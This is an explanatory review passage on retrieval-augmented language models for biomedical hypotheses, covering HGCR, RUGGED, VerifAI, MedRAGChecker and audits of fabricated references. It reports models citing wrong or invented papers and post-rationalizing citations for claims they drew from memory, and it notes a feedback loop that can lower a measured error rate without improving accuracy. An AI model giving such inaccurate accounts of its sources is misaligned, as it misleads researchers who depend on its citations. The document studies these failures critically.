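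| Task | Molecule in databases: GPT-4o mini alone | Molecule in databases: CLADD | Molecule missing: GPT-4o mini alone | Molecule missing: CLADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins activated | 1.15% | 3.04% | 1.13% | 2.67% |
| Proteins inhibited | 1.02% | 4.83% | 0.87% | 3.24% |

CLADD runs on GPT-4o mini, so the comparison is fair. Retrieval helped even when the molecule was missing, though by less. However, even in the best case, more than 95% of the guesses did not match a recorded target, although some of those may be real interactions that nobody has recorded.

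An example from Lee and colleagues also shows how a correct prediction can rest on poor reasoning. They asked CLADD which proteins a certain molecule would activate, and its answers correctly included the receptor ADRA1A. A test that scored only the prediction would count this as a success, but CLADD's main argument was that the molecule resembles naftopidil, a prostate drug that blocks this family of receptors. That resemblance is, if anything, a reason to expect the opposite effect.

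### A graph with dates and a feedback loop

HGCR is closer to the real task because it writes full explanations, and Tyagin and colleagues tested it on connections that were new to its graph. Each link in the graph is labeled with the publication years of its abstracts, so the researchers could exclude everything published after 2021. This meant that none of the abstracts HGCR retrieved could contain the answer.

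Tyagin and colleagues trained HGCR's ranking model on earlier discoveries. It learned to score positive paths, whose concepts all appear in later papers about the pair, above three kinds of decoy:

- real paths through concepts that the later papers did not mention;
- good paths with one concept replaced at random;
- good paths accompanied by abstracts that mention the concepts separately instead of together.

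The resulting average precision of about 0.54 compares with 0.15 for MedCPT, a general biomedical search model that ignores paths.

After the language model has written an explanation, a feedback loop checks it and can send it back for rewriting:

1. SemRep extracts triples from the explanation.
2. AGATHA, an earlier hypothesis-generation program by some of the same researchers, looks for each triple in its own network of biomedical relations.
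3. If the triple isn't there, AGATHA estimates how plausible it is and compares it with randomly generated pairs of related concepts. The triple passes if it ranks in the top 10%.
4. If it fails, HGCR flags the sentence and works out which abstract most likely led to it. It replaces that abstract with another one for the same link, choosing the unused abstract closest in meaning to the flagged sentence.
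5. The language model writes the explanation again from the new set of abstracts. The loop stops when every sentence passes or after five rounds.

Tyagin and colleagues compared three versions of the system on 106 pairs. They defined the error rate as the share of extracted triples that fail AGATHA's check.

| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval and loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
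| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 1.2% | 4.5% | 2.1% |

Retrieval alone did not lower the error rate for any of the three models, and it nearly quadrupled the rate for Llama-3.3 70B, the largest. Adding the loop to retrieval cut the rate by more than half for each model, but Llama-3.3 70B still made fewer errors without retrieval than with retrieval and the loop.

### What the error rate measures

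The improvement from the loop is partly circular, because AGATHA both guides the revisions and scores the result. The model rewrites an explanation until AGATHA no longer flags it, so the measured error rate would almost certainly fall whether or not the explanations became more accurate.

AGATHA also scores a claim's plausibility without comparing the claim with the abstracts in the prompt, so it can pass a plausible claim that has no source and fail a surprising one that an abstract states outright. In the icariin explanation, a claim that the compound reduces apathy could pass even if no study had examined icariin and apathy. The 4.5% rate therefore doesn't measure the share of unsupported claims, which could be much higher.

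SemRep found only 42% of the relations in Kilicoglu's test, even on the more generous count. If it does no better on generated text, more than half of what an explanation asserts never reaches AGATHA's check. A rewrite could even lower the measured error rate by rewording a claim so that SemRep misses it.

Tyagin and colleagues warn that the rule for replacing abstracts may also amplify errors made early on. Searching for a similar abstract may find better evidence for a flagged claim that is true but poorly sourced, but if the claim is false, the search finds whichever abstract most resembles it.

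Their other measures don't depend on AGATHA's check, and they give a mixed picture. Three language models graded the explanations for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval and loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 3.81 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.54 | 3.36 | 3.29 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 4.00 | 3.65 | 3.67 |

All three models scored highest without retrieval, and the loop made little difference. For Llama-3.1 8B, it cut AGATHA's error rate by two-thirds while the correctness score fell slightly. One problem with these grades is that Llama-3.3 70B, one of the judges, graded some of its own output.

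Retrieval did better when Tyagin and colleagues compared the explanations with the abstracts that later reported each connection. It brought every model's explanations closer to those abstracts in shared medical terms and on two measures of similarity in meaning. The loop then moved them slightly further away. Retrieval may have steered the models toward the concepts that researchers went on to discuss, but an explanation can resemble a later paper and still contain unsupported claims.

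### Why the largest model did best alone

Tyagin and colleagues point out that the models without retrieval had an unfair advantage. These models' training data included papers from 2022 onward, so it may have covered the discoveries that HGCR had to explain from older abstracts. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, which could be why only Llama-3.3 70B had such a low error rate without retrieval.

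That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with retrieval used the same trained model and its error rate still rose from 1.2% to 4.5%. The retrieved abstracts must have changed what the model wrote. Perhaps it relied less on its training and wrote more about indirect connections, since the prompt instructed it to build a narrative from the abstracts. The rise might also include accurate statements from the abstracts that AGATHA rated implausible. Someone would have to read the flagged sentences to find out.

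For a new hypothesis, no model's training data could contain the answer, so answering from memory would probably have less of an advantage. A cleaner test would use only discoveries published after the models' training ended. Tyagin and colleagues consider this hardly feasible because new models are released so quickly.

The loop ran on three paths for each of the 106 pairs, or 318 times per model. With Llama-3.3 70B, 177 explanations passed in the first round, but 24 still had a flagged sentence after five rounds. These failures may be useful, because a system could send those 24 explanations to a person instead of presenting them like the rest. The extra rounds take time, and the average response took 118 seconds with the loop and 36 without it.

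The expert review can't show whether retrieval helped, because it covered only five pairs, with one explanation for each, and included no explanations written without retrieval. The experts found all five explanations plausible. At least two of the pairs were hardly new, since bupropion's action on the dopamine transporter is standard pharmacology and a 2024 paper had already studied isavuconazole with sunitinib.

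### Whether the retrieved text itself matters

When retrieval improves a score, the improvement may not come from the documents' information about the subject. Hays and Richardson (2026), in *RAG-GNN*, tried to separate the contribution of a network's structure from that of retrieved documents. They used 379 cancer-related proteins, 3,498 interactions between them and 1,895 short documents about what the proteins do. Their program turned each protein into a list of numbers rather than writing explanations, and they tested how well those numbers grouped the proteins by function.

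An earlier version of the paper reported that the network contributed 77.3% of the predictive information and that 8.6% came only from the documents. A revised analysis gives a very different breakdown:

| Source of the information | Share |
|---|---|
| Available from either the network or the documents | 95.6% |
| Only the documents | 6.2% |
| Only the network | 0.1% |
| Only the two combined | 0.4% |

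The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because they are separate estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the documents' own contribution runs from 0% to 12.7%, so the documents may have added nothing that the network lacked.

Hays and Richardson also shuffled the documents, so that each protein received text written for another. They measured the grouping with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when proteins with the same function sit closer together. The score was −0.154 with no documents and −0.103 with either the right documents or the shuffled ones, so the documents helped equally whether or not they described the right protein. Hays and Richardson suggest that any of the documents supplied useful general vocabulary. In the earlier version of the paper, shuffling had removed 79% of the gain on a different measure, so the finding is not very stable.

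The study's task is very different from HGCR's. Hays and Richardson generated the documents from templates, five for each protein, and real abstracts are much more varied. But shuffling would also be a good test for systems that write explanations. An abstract about one protein can't support a claim about another, so if an explanation scored just as well with the wrong abstracts, the score would not be measuring support.

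### When the graph causes the error

*Explainable Biomedical Hypothesis Generation via Retrieval Augmented Generation enabled Large Language Models* (Pelletier, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) describes RUGGED, which adds a prediction step. Its graph has 219,450 entities and about 6.3 million links. One program predicts missing links between drugs and diseases, and another shows which existing links influenced each prediction most. Language models then search the graph and a collection of papers to answer a researcher's questions. The abstract of the journal version, *Evidence-based Knowledge Synthesis and Hypothesis Validation* (Pelletier, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), states that RUGGED reduces hallucinations but gives no figure.

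The sample conversation in the 2024 version contains two errors that seem to come from the graph or from how the system used it. A user asked for the most commonly prescribed drug in each of three classes. RUGGED ranked the drugs by their number of links, and the model presented the top-ranked ones, pindolol, quinidine and sorafenib, as the most prescribed. A drug's number of links reflects how much the databases record about it, not how often doctors prescribe it.

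RUGGED also listed nifedipine as a beta blocker, although it is a calcium-channel blocker. This probably happened because RUGGED looked up beta blockers using the code C07, which also covers products that combine a beta blocker with nifedipine. A reader who traced the answer back to the graph would find a real record for it.

A graph can also return nothing. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of AI summaries of clinical trials, used a graph that ended in December 2020, and 43.2% of the abstracts it needed fell outside that coverage. An early version of the system, which looked up papers by drug and disease name, found two for trastuzumab and none for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab, though all three are major cancer drugs. *Faithful by Design* attributes the gaps to the cutoff date and to missing variants of drug names. When the graph returns no papers, the model again has to rely on what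 it learned in training, and the user may not realize it.

### Newer comparisons

Joy and Su, as well as Tyagin's group, used models released in 2024. Stronger models may gain less from retrieval. On the gene questions, it added 24.8 percentage points for GPT-4o mini but only 8.8 for GPT-4o. Retrieval could still be necessary for findings published after a model's training, or for facts too obscure for it to have learned.

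The effect of retrieval can differ sharply between models on the same task. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026) tested retrieval with three models that write artificial cancer records in a fixed format. Retrieval improved one model's output, had no measurable effect on the second's and made the third's collapse. This suggests that a gain with one model may not carry over to another, although writing records is a different task from explaining mechanisms.

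*DeepRoot* (2026) comes closest to measuring unsupported claims directly. It describes a system that turned the *Shen Nong Ben Cao Jing*, an ancient Chinese text on medicines, into a verified knowledge graph. A language model that used the graph produced substantially less hallucinated evidence than the same approach without a graph. The model also did better than models that queried the same biomedical databases directly, which fits GeneGPT's poor results. Checking links before they enter the graph may therefore matter more than giving a model access to more data.

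But *DeepRoot* used language models as judges, and they relied only on what they had learned in training. Such a judge can mistake a real finding for an invented one if the paper appeared after its training. *DeepRoot* notes this problem in judging Biomni, a biomedical agent that can look up recent papers.

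## What does a citation establish?

A citation lets a reader check a claim against a paper instead of relying on a model's memory. It can pass or fail three separate tests:

- *Existence:* the cited paper is real, and the reference leads to it.
- *Support:* the paper states or entails the claim.
- *Reliance:* the model used the paper when it wrote the claim.

HGCR's explanations show how a claim can pass one of these tests and fail another. The study of three other antifungals exists, but it would not support the sentence "isavuconazole raises sunitinib levels". A pharmacology textbook would support the statement that bupropion blocks the dopamine transporter, but a model that wrote the statement from memory and found the textbook afterwards did not rely on the textbook. A claim can also pass all three tests and be false, because the cited paper may be wrong.

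### Whether the paper exists

Two large audits from 2026 counted references to papers that do not exist. Both examined published papers, not the output of RAG systems.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports an audit of about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers. The audit ran from January 2023 to February 18, 2026. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had a PMID, the number the PubMed database gives each paper it lists. Software looked up each PMID and compared the record with the reference as printed. When the two didn't match, it filtered out formatting problems such as shortened titles, then searched for the title in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases. A reference counted as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and as a reference error if the title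 was real but the PMID was wrong.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 among papers from January and early February 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the software's precision at 91%, so several hundred of the 4,046 may be false alarms. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the software missed.

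Fake references can be hard to spot. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a paper on a urological operation in which 18 of 30 references were invented. Each fake fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

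In the second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. Some titles had no match even before language models came into use, usually because of odd formatting or an obscure source, so they counted only the rise above that earlier level as hallucinated. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025, a much larger number than in the first audit, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

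### Why the totals differ

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | PubMed Central (open-access papers) | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN, PubMed Central |
| Period covered by the total | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2025 |
| References included | Only those with a PMID | All that appear to be academic |
| What counts | A title found in none of four databases | The rise in unmatched titles since language models arrived |
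| Total | 4,046 | 146,932 |

The additional repositories that Zhao and colleagues covered explain only a small part of the gap between their estimate and that of Topaz and colleagues. PubMed Central accounts for 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August 2025, or 0.27% of its references that month. With about 51 references per paper, that comes to nearly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

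Excluding references without a PMID probably explains much of the rest. PubMed has no record of an invented paper, so a reference to one has a PMID only if a person or program attached another paper's number. Topaz's group describe the excluded 23% as mostly websites, books and reports, but it presumably includes many invented papers too.

Zhao's method could also overcount, because the share of unmatched titles would rise without any hallucination if authors began citing more sources that the databases don't cover. Zhao's group used a language model to remove non-academic references, which should limit this error but may not eliminate it. Their total can't show that any particular reference is fake, but it is probably a better guide to the scale of hallucination than the *Lancet* total, which is better read as a minimum.

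Neither audit gives an error rate for a system like HGCR. Whoever wrote the audited papers may have used a chatbot without retrieval, corrected some of its references, or invented references without any AI. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the *Lancet* audit could not determine the cause, and lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct among the possibilities.

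The audits do show that journals rarely catch these references. Zhao's group compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85.3% of those references were still there. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. A search result that shows a title but no paper is therefore poor evidence that the paper exists.

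### What a database identifier can prevent

A RAG system can avoid almost all fabricated references if software, rather than the model, controls the reference list. The software retrieves abstracts by PMID and stores the PMIDs. After the model writes its answer, the software rejects any PMID that isn't stored and prints each remaining paper's title and authors from the database record. An invented paper has no record, so it can't appear in the list.

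A model that receives real abstracts can still cite a wrong PMID. In *VerifAI*, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, Mistral-7B, ten abstracts with their PMIDs for each of 908 questions. Its answers contained 26 PMIDs that matched none of the supplied abstracts. After the researchers trained it on examples of well-referenced answers, the number fell to 3. Comparing each cited PMID with the ten supplied would have caught all of these errors, both before and after training.

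Web search does not offer the same protection. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a study by Shin and colleagues in which three models with web search wrote 270 reviews of cardiology topics. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found errors in 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors, or about 14 references at most, were outright fabrications. In 77% of the errors, the PMID was valid but led to a different article.

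Yesil Science describes the new danger as real papers "cited for claims they never actually made", but a PMID that leads to the wrong article is a different fault. The paper the model named may still support the claim, and a correct PMID doesn't guarantee that it does. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether cited papers support the claims attached to them. It does show that wrong details are now far more common than invented papers, at least for models that can search.

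In another test, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* asked the model about orthopedic guidelines and found that 49.34% of its citations were correct in every bibliographic detail. A small typing error counted the same as a wrong paper, and one medical student graded each response. The study calls its figure an upper bound on citation reliability because it did not check whether the papers supported the claims. The figure is an upper bound if a reliable citation must be both accurate and supportive, but a reference with a misspelled author name can still lead a reader to a paper that supports the claim.

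An identifier can't prevent misattribution, in which the model cites a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. For example, a sentence that cited the antifungal study for isavuconazole's effect on sunitinib would pass every check described so far.

### Measuring support

Researchers usually score support with two measures. *DocLens* (2023), a method for evaluating medical text, defines both. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support:

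citation recall = supported statements ÷ all statements.

If a statement has several citations, they count together. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that do some work:

citation precision = citations that contribute support ÷ all citations.

A citation contributes to a supported statement if its source supports the statement alone or if removing the source would leave the statement unsupported. Low recall means statements lack evidence, while low precision means readers have to open papers that don't help.

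The table gives scores for an invented five-sentence paragraph about a disease that scars the lungs. The drug, the kinase and papers A to E are also invented.

| Sentence | Cited papers | What the papers report | Supported? | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X inhibits kinase K | A | Drug X inhibits K in a test tube | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| K is overactive in patients' lungs, and extra K causes scarring in mice | B, C | B reports the finding in patients, C the one in mice | Yes | 2 of 2 |
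| Mice without K develop less scarring | D, E | D reports this; E describes the structure of K | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| K also controls cell movement | None | – | No | – |
| Drug X reduces scarring in patients | A, D | Neither gave drug X to patients | No | 0 of 2 |

Three of the five sentences are supported, so citation recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Four of the seven citations contribute, so citation precision is 4 ÷ 7, or about 57%.

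The last sentence presents a bridging inference as a finding. A drug researcher would care most about this sentence, yet it counts no more toward recall than the aside about cell movement. Deleting it would raise recall to 75% and precision to 80%, but would also remove the hypothesis. Rewording it as "drug X might reduce scarring in patients, an inference from A and D" would make clear that it is an inference, but recall would stay at 60% because no paper entails it. For hypotheses, a scorer should therefore count labeled inferences separately.

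Trivial citations can distort the scores too. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. Its response had five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which mostly repeat the question, and none on the answer, "three months". An explanation of a drug could likewise cite six papers for what the disease is and none for how the drug reaches its target.

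### How often the cited paper supports the claim

Košprdić and colleagues, citing two 2023 studies, report that only about half of generated sentences had proper citations and that about 75% of those citations supported the claim. One of the studies examined general search engines, and both are old for this field.

SourceCheckup (2025) checked whether the sources that language models cited in medical answers supported each statement. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, SourceCheckup's main finding was that valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models with retrieval. The same paper points out that a source can support a claim and still be unsuitable for the reader's purpose, for example because of its study design or population. A mouse experiment may fully support a sentence about mice but give little reason to expect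 the same effect in patients.

TREC BioGen is a shared task in which research teams build systems to answer the same biomedical questions. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) explains that the 2024 task required systems to attribute each statement to specific supporting documents. The 2025 task asked systems to cite sources for each sentence and added a separate exercise in finding papers that refute a given claim. The exercise matters because neither citation precision nor citation recall penalizes an answer for leaving out contrary evidence. If the invented paragraph left out a sixth paper reporting that mice without K scar just as badly, both of its scores would stay the same.

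### How VerifAI checks its own citations

VerifAI, the open-source search engine that Košprdić and colleagues built for biomedical questions, tests support after it has written an answer:

1. It retrieves ten PubMed abstracts for the question.
2. The trained version of Mistral-7B writes an answer, with a PMID after each claim.
3. Software separates the answer into claims and uses each PMID to fetch the cited abstract.
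4. A second, smaller model performs an entailment check. It reads the claim and the abstract and chooses "support", "contradict" or "no evidence".
5. The screen shows supported sentences in green, partly supported ones in yellow or orange, contradicted ones in red and those without a reference in gray. A user who points at a sentence sees the most similar sentence from the abstract.

The last step is useful even when the checker is wrong, because the user can compare the two sentences directly.

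The researchers trained the checker on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that experts had written and compared with abstracts. It correctly labeled 108 of 122 claims that it had not seen. It was weakest on contradictions. Of the 27 claims that an abstract contradicted, it labeled four as supported and two as having no evidence. One of those two claims was that the most common side effects of semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, are cardiovascular. The abstract reported that they were gastrointestinal but did not explicitly deny the cardiovascular claim.

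Accuracy fell to 52% on HealthVer, a set of claims about COVID-19, so a good score on one kind of claim may not carry over to another. Claims about drug mechanisms could be harder or easier.

Košprdić's group also ran the whole system on 178 questions. The checker's labels matched those from GPT-4 or GPT-4o on 81% to 84% of claims. These figures measure agreement between models rather than accuracy, and the two GPT models had been right on only about 80% of the SciFact claims. When the checker reported a contradiction, the GPT labels matched in only 8% to 19% of cases. Most of the contradictions it reported may therefore be false alarms, although an expert would have to read them to be sure.

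VerifAI compares claims with abstracts, not full papers, and an abstract can misstate the paper's results. For example, the VerifAI paper's own abstract states that the checker outperformed GPT-4 on HealthVer, but the results section compares the two on claims from SciFact. A checker that read only the abstract would mark the claim about HealthVer as supported.

The checker also considers one claim and one abstract at a time. The second sentence of the invented paragraph needs both B and C, so neither paper would fully support it alone. The reverse problem is worse for hypotheses. If an explanation consists of accurate, well-cited links and leaves the conclusion to the reader, the checker can mark every sentence green even though no paper connects the drug to the disease.

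### Whether the model relied on the paper

Some systems write the answer first and then look for sources, which *C²-Cite* (2026) calls post-hoc attribution. Others produce the citations along with the text, which it calls in-generation attribution. Post-hoc citations can't show where the answer came from, because they were found after it was written. In-generation citations might, but the model may still have produced the claim from parametric memory and then chosen whichever abstract seemed to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

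Under one definition, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions: the document was among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. A faithful citation must therefore be more than correct. For example, a model might state from its training alone that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and cite a retrieved document that confirms this but had no effect on the statement.

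To look for post-rationalization, they tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. They took short phrases from its answers, typically two to four tokens long, added them to documents otherwise unrelated to the claim, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the original phrase, the model cited the altered document for it in 57% of cases if the document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% if it was random.

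*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

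This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates are well below 57%, but the two studies used different models and phrases, and Khan and Bhuyan also counted answers that did not repeat the phrase.

The control showed that a high citation rate in this kind of test is not, by itself, evidence of post-rationalization. When the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the new answer cited that passage at least once in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the added words, the figure was 100%, because the researchers had chosen only passages that the model already cited.

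Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web-based questions. Khan and Bhuyan could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, and they gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. Still, the result makes sense because the training didn't reward the agents for citing the right passage.

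Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of the behavior. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the change, the passage about the television episode did contain the words of the answer. The model could have been following the instructions clumsily when it cited that passage. Nobody checked by hand how often each reading applied.

Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a model used the source it cites. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model can produce identical text whether it took a fact from a document or from memory, and argues that testing faithfulness requires looking inside the model. Another option is to ask the model. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) has models list the sources they relied on, then compares the list with the sources that influenced the answer. Its score gives 0.50 to a model that lists every source, lists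 none or picks at random, so a model can't do well by naming everything it read. The study found that training on counterfactual examples makes these lists more accurate.

For a single claim in a drug hypothesis, whether the cited paper supports the claim matters more than whether the model relied on the paper. If a paper shows that imatinib inhibits BCR-ABL, a researcher can use that evidence however the model came to cite it. Reliance matters more when several citations together make a case. Suppose a model wrote from memory that a loss of dopamine causes apathy in vascular dementia, then attached three abstracts because they agreed. A reader who checked them could find all three citations accurate and still not learn of a fourth study that found no such link.

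## How much of the checking can software do?

Software can check the separate claims in an explanation quickly and cheaply, and it catches many errors. It is much less reliable on claims about causes and on claims that no source addresses, and a new drug hypothesis depends on both. The icariin explanation contained eleven atomic claims, and a person would have to read several papers to check them. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks about 180 claims a minute at $0.0004 each, so it would check all eleven in about four seconds.

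### The usual procedure

Most automatic checkers work in four steps:

1. *Split.* A language model breaks the text into atomic claims.
2. *Search.* Software finds passages or database records about each claim, or fetches the paper that the text cites.
3. *Judge.* A model performs an entailment check and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or neither.
4. *Revise or flag.* The system rewrites the claims that failed, or marks them for the reader.

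VerifAI, the search engine with colored sentences, stops at flagging. HGCR's feedback loop rewrites.

Errors can enter at every step, including the first. Ji and colleagues inspected 50 sets of claims their models had extracted from medical answers. In 12 sets a model had split one fact into two, and in 8 it had merged several facts into one. In 3 it had added a claim that was not in the answer, such as a preference for one type of blood pressure drug over another in diabetic patients.

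Splitting can also remove the claim that matters most. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, point out that if software rewrites "A because B" as two claims, it can miss an error in the link between them. For example, it would split "patients with vascular dementia become apathetic because they lose dopamine" into "patients with vascular dementia become apathetic" and "patients with vascular dementia lose dopamine". Both could be true even if the loss of dopamine did not cause the apathy.

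Iqbal and colleagues instead group related clauses into "snippets" and check each group as a unit. They regrouped 5,755 atomic claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 snippets. Checking snippets caught false statements at least as well as checking atomic claims. Of the kinds of clauses they merged, the gain was largest for causal and conditional chains, the form a mechanistic explanation takes. But a checker can overlook one false claim grouped with several true ones, so they leave such claims separate. For a drug hypothesis, it probably makes sense to check each link alone and then the chain as a whole.

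The judge can only assess the text that the search step retrieves. The checker described in *Med-V1* (2026) reads only titles and abstracts, so it will not find support for a finding that a paper reports only in its full text. Reviewers of the checker's output therefore put such cases in a separate category instead of counting them as model errors. These cases could be common with drug mechanisms, since abstracts tend to leave out details such as dose or cell type.

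Whether a checker judges a claim to be supported depends on how its instructions define "support". The prompt in *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) requires evidence sufficient to conclude that a claim is "true or highly likely true", which combines support with truth. Ji and colleagues instead told their model to use only the passages and to choose "neutral" if the evidence was missing. The two checkers could give different verdicts on the same claim and passage even if both had read the passage correctly.

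### Combining text with a graph

A text-only check cannot detect when a passage leaves out something important. MedRAGChecker is meant to solve this by giving each claim two scores between 0 and 1. The text score, p, is the estimated probability that the retrieved passages entail the claim. The graph score, s, measures how plausible the claim is according to a knowledge graph.

The text score comes from three small models that Ji and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts. Their combined verdicts matched GPT-4.1's on 87.4% of claims, but mostly because they were good at recognizing neutral ones. Their F1 score was 0.95 for neutral claims, 0.53 for supported ones and 0.41 for contradicted ones. GPT-4.1 is itself an imperfect standard. Its verdicts matched GPT-4o's on 96.2% of claims from a set of research questions, but on only 32.1% from a set of questions posted on Reddit.

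To combine the two scores, MedRAGChecker uses the formula

P = σ(β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s)).

Here logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), which is zero when x is 0.5, very large when x is close to 1, and very negative when x is close to 0. A score near 0 or 1 therefore counts for more than one near 0.5. The function σ(y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−y)) turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. The weight β sets how much the text counts relative to the graph.

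If the system applied this formula to every claim, an accidental match in the graph could override good textual evidence. Ji and colleagues therefore added a gating rule:

- if p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3, use the formula;
- otherwise, ignore the graph and set P = p.

The graph affects the score only when the text strongly favors a claim and the graph strongly disfavors it. This happened for 12.3% of the claims that the system could link to a graph.

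Their worked example is the claim "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". The claim is dangerously wrong, because aspirin can trigger Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the liver and brain, in these children. The retrieved passages did not mention the syndrome, and the text score was 0.93. The graph score was 0.05, so the gating rule applied. Ji and colleagues give the combined score as 0.18 without stating the weight, but a β of about 0.26 reproduces it:

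logit(0.93) ≈ 2.59 and logit(0.05) ≈ −2.94

0.26 × 2.59 + 0.74 × (−2.94) ≈ −1.50

σ(−1.50) ≈ 0.18.

The claim fails because 0.18 is below the usual threshold of 0.5. But Ji and colleagues recommend a β of 0.7 for people using the system on new data, which would raise the combined score to about 0.72, and the claim would pass. With these two scores, the claim fails only if β is below about 0.53. The recommended settings also rescale the graph scores, which could help, but at a β of 0.7 the claim would still pass unless the graph score were about 0.002 or lower.

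The combined score also mixes a text score, which measures whether the retrieved passages support the claim, with a graph score, which is closer to a judgment of whether the claim is true. If a retrieved passage had stated that aspirin is safe for these children, the claim would be supported but false. A reader who saw only a combined score of 0.18 couldn't tell whether the source was missing or wrong, so showing both scores would be more useful.

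### What a larger graph changes

Ji and colleagues tested two graphs. DRKG, the smaller one, was built to find new uses for existing drugs and contained the entities in 62.7% of the claims. BioPortal, a large collection of medical vocabularies, contained them in 94.2%. They report that, on average, using DRKG raised the "hallucination rate" from 29.2% to 34.2%, while using BioPortal lowered it to 25.2%. They attribute the difference to coverage.

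The results for the three models that wrote the answers are less tidy:

| Model that wrote the answers | Text only | DRKG | BioPortal without gating | BioPortal with gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% | 15.7% | 13.5% |

The smaller graph nearly doubled the rate for Meditron3-8B but halved it for Med-Qwen2-7B. These figures average 19.9% for text only, 21.1% for DRKG and 15.0% for BioPortal with gating. The reported averages are different but in the same order.

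Besides coverage, the graphs differed in how Ji and colleagues scored links, and they used the gating rule only with BioPortal. Without the rule, BioPortal's average was 20.4%, slightly worse than using no graph. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the gating rule than from coverage.

Even that is puzzling, because the rule can only lower a claim's score, so it should never increase the share of claims counted as supported. Yet that share was higher than with the text-only check for all three models, rising from 52.7% to 54.6% for Meditron3-8B. Some other step, perhaps the conversion of scores into labels, must explain part of the change.

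High coverage can also be misleading, because a graph can contain the entities in a claim without recording a relation between them. If the hypothesis is new, nobody may ever have recorded one. BioPortal can give a pair of terms a score of up to 0.7 just because they share some broader categories.

The answers were the same in every column of the table, and only the checker's verdicts changed. A lower rate could mean that the graph removed false alarms, or that it made the checker miss real errors. To find out which, two annotators judged 86 claims whose verdicts had changed when the system added BioPortal. They agreed with the combined verdict on 69.8% and with the text-only verdict on 63.4%.

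These two percentages add up to more than 100%, but when two verdicts on a claim differ, a person can agree with at most one of them. Either the figures include some claims whose verdicts did not change, or one figure is wrong. The difference between the figures also amounts to only five or six claims.

The annotators also had to judge each claim from the retrieved passages alone. If a passage wrongly stated that aspirin was safe for these children, an annotator who followed the instructions would mark the claim as supported and count the graph's correction as a mistake. The study therefore can't show how well the graph catches false claims that the passages support, although catching them was the main reason for adding the graph.

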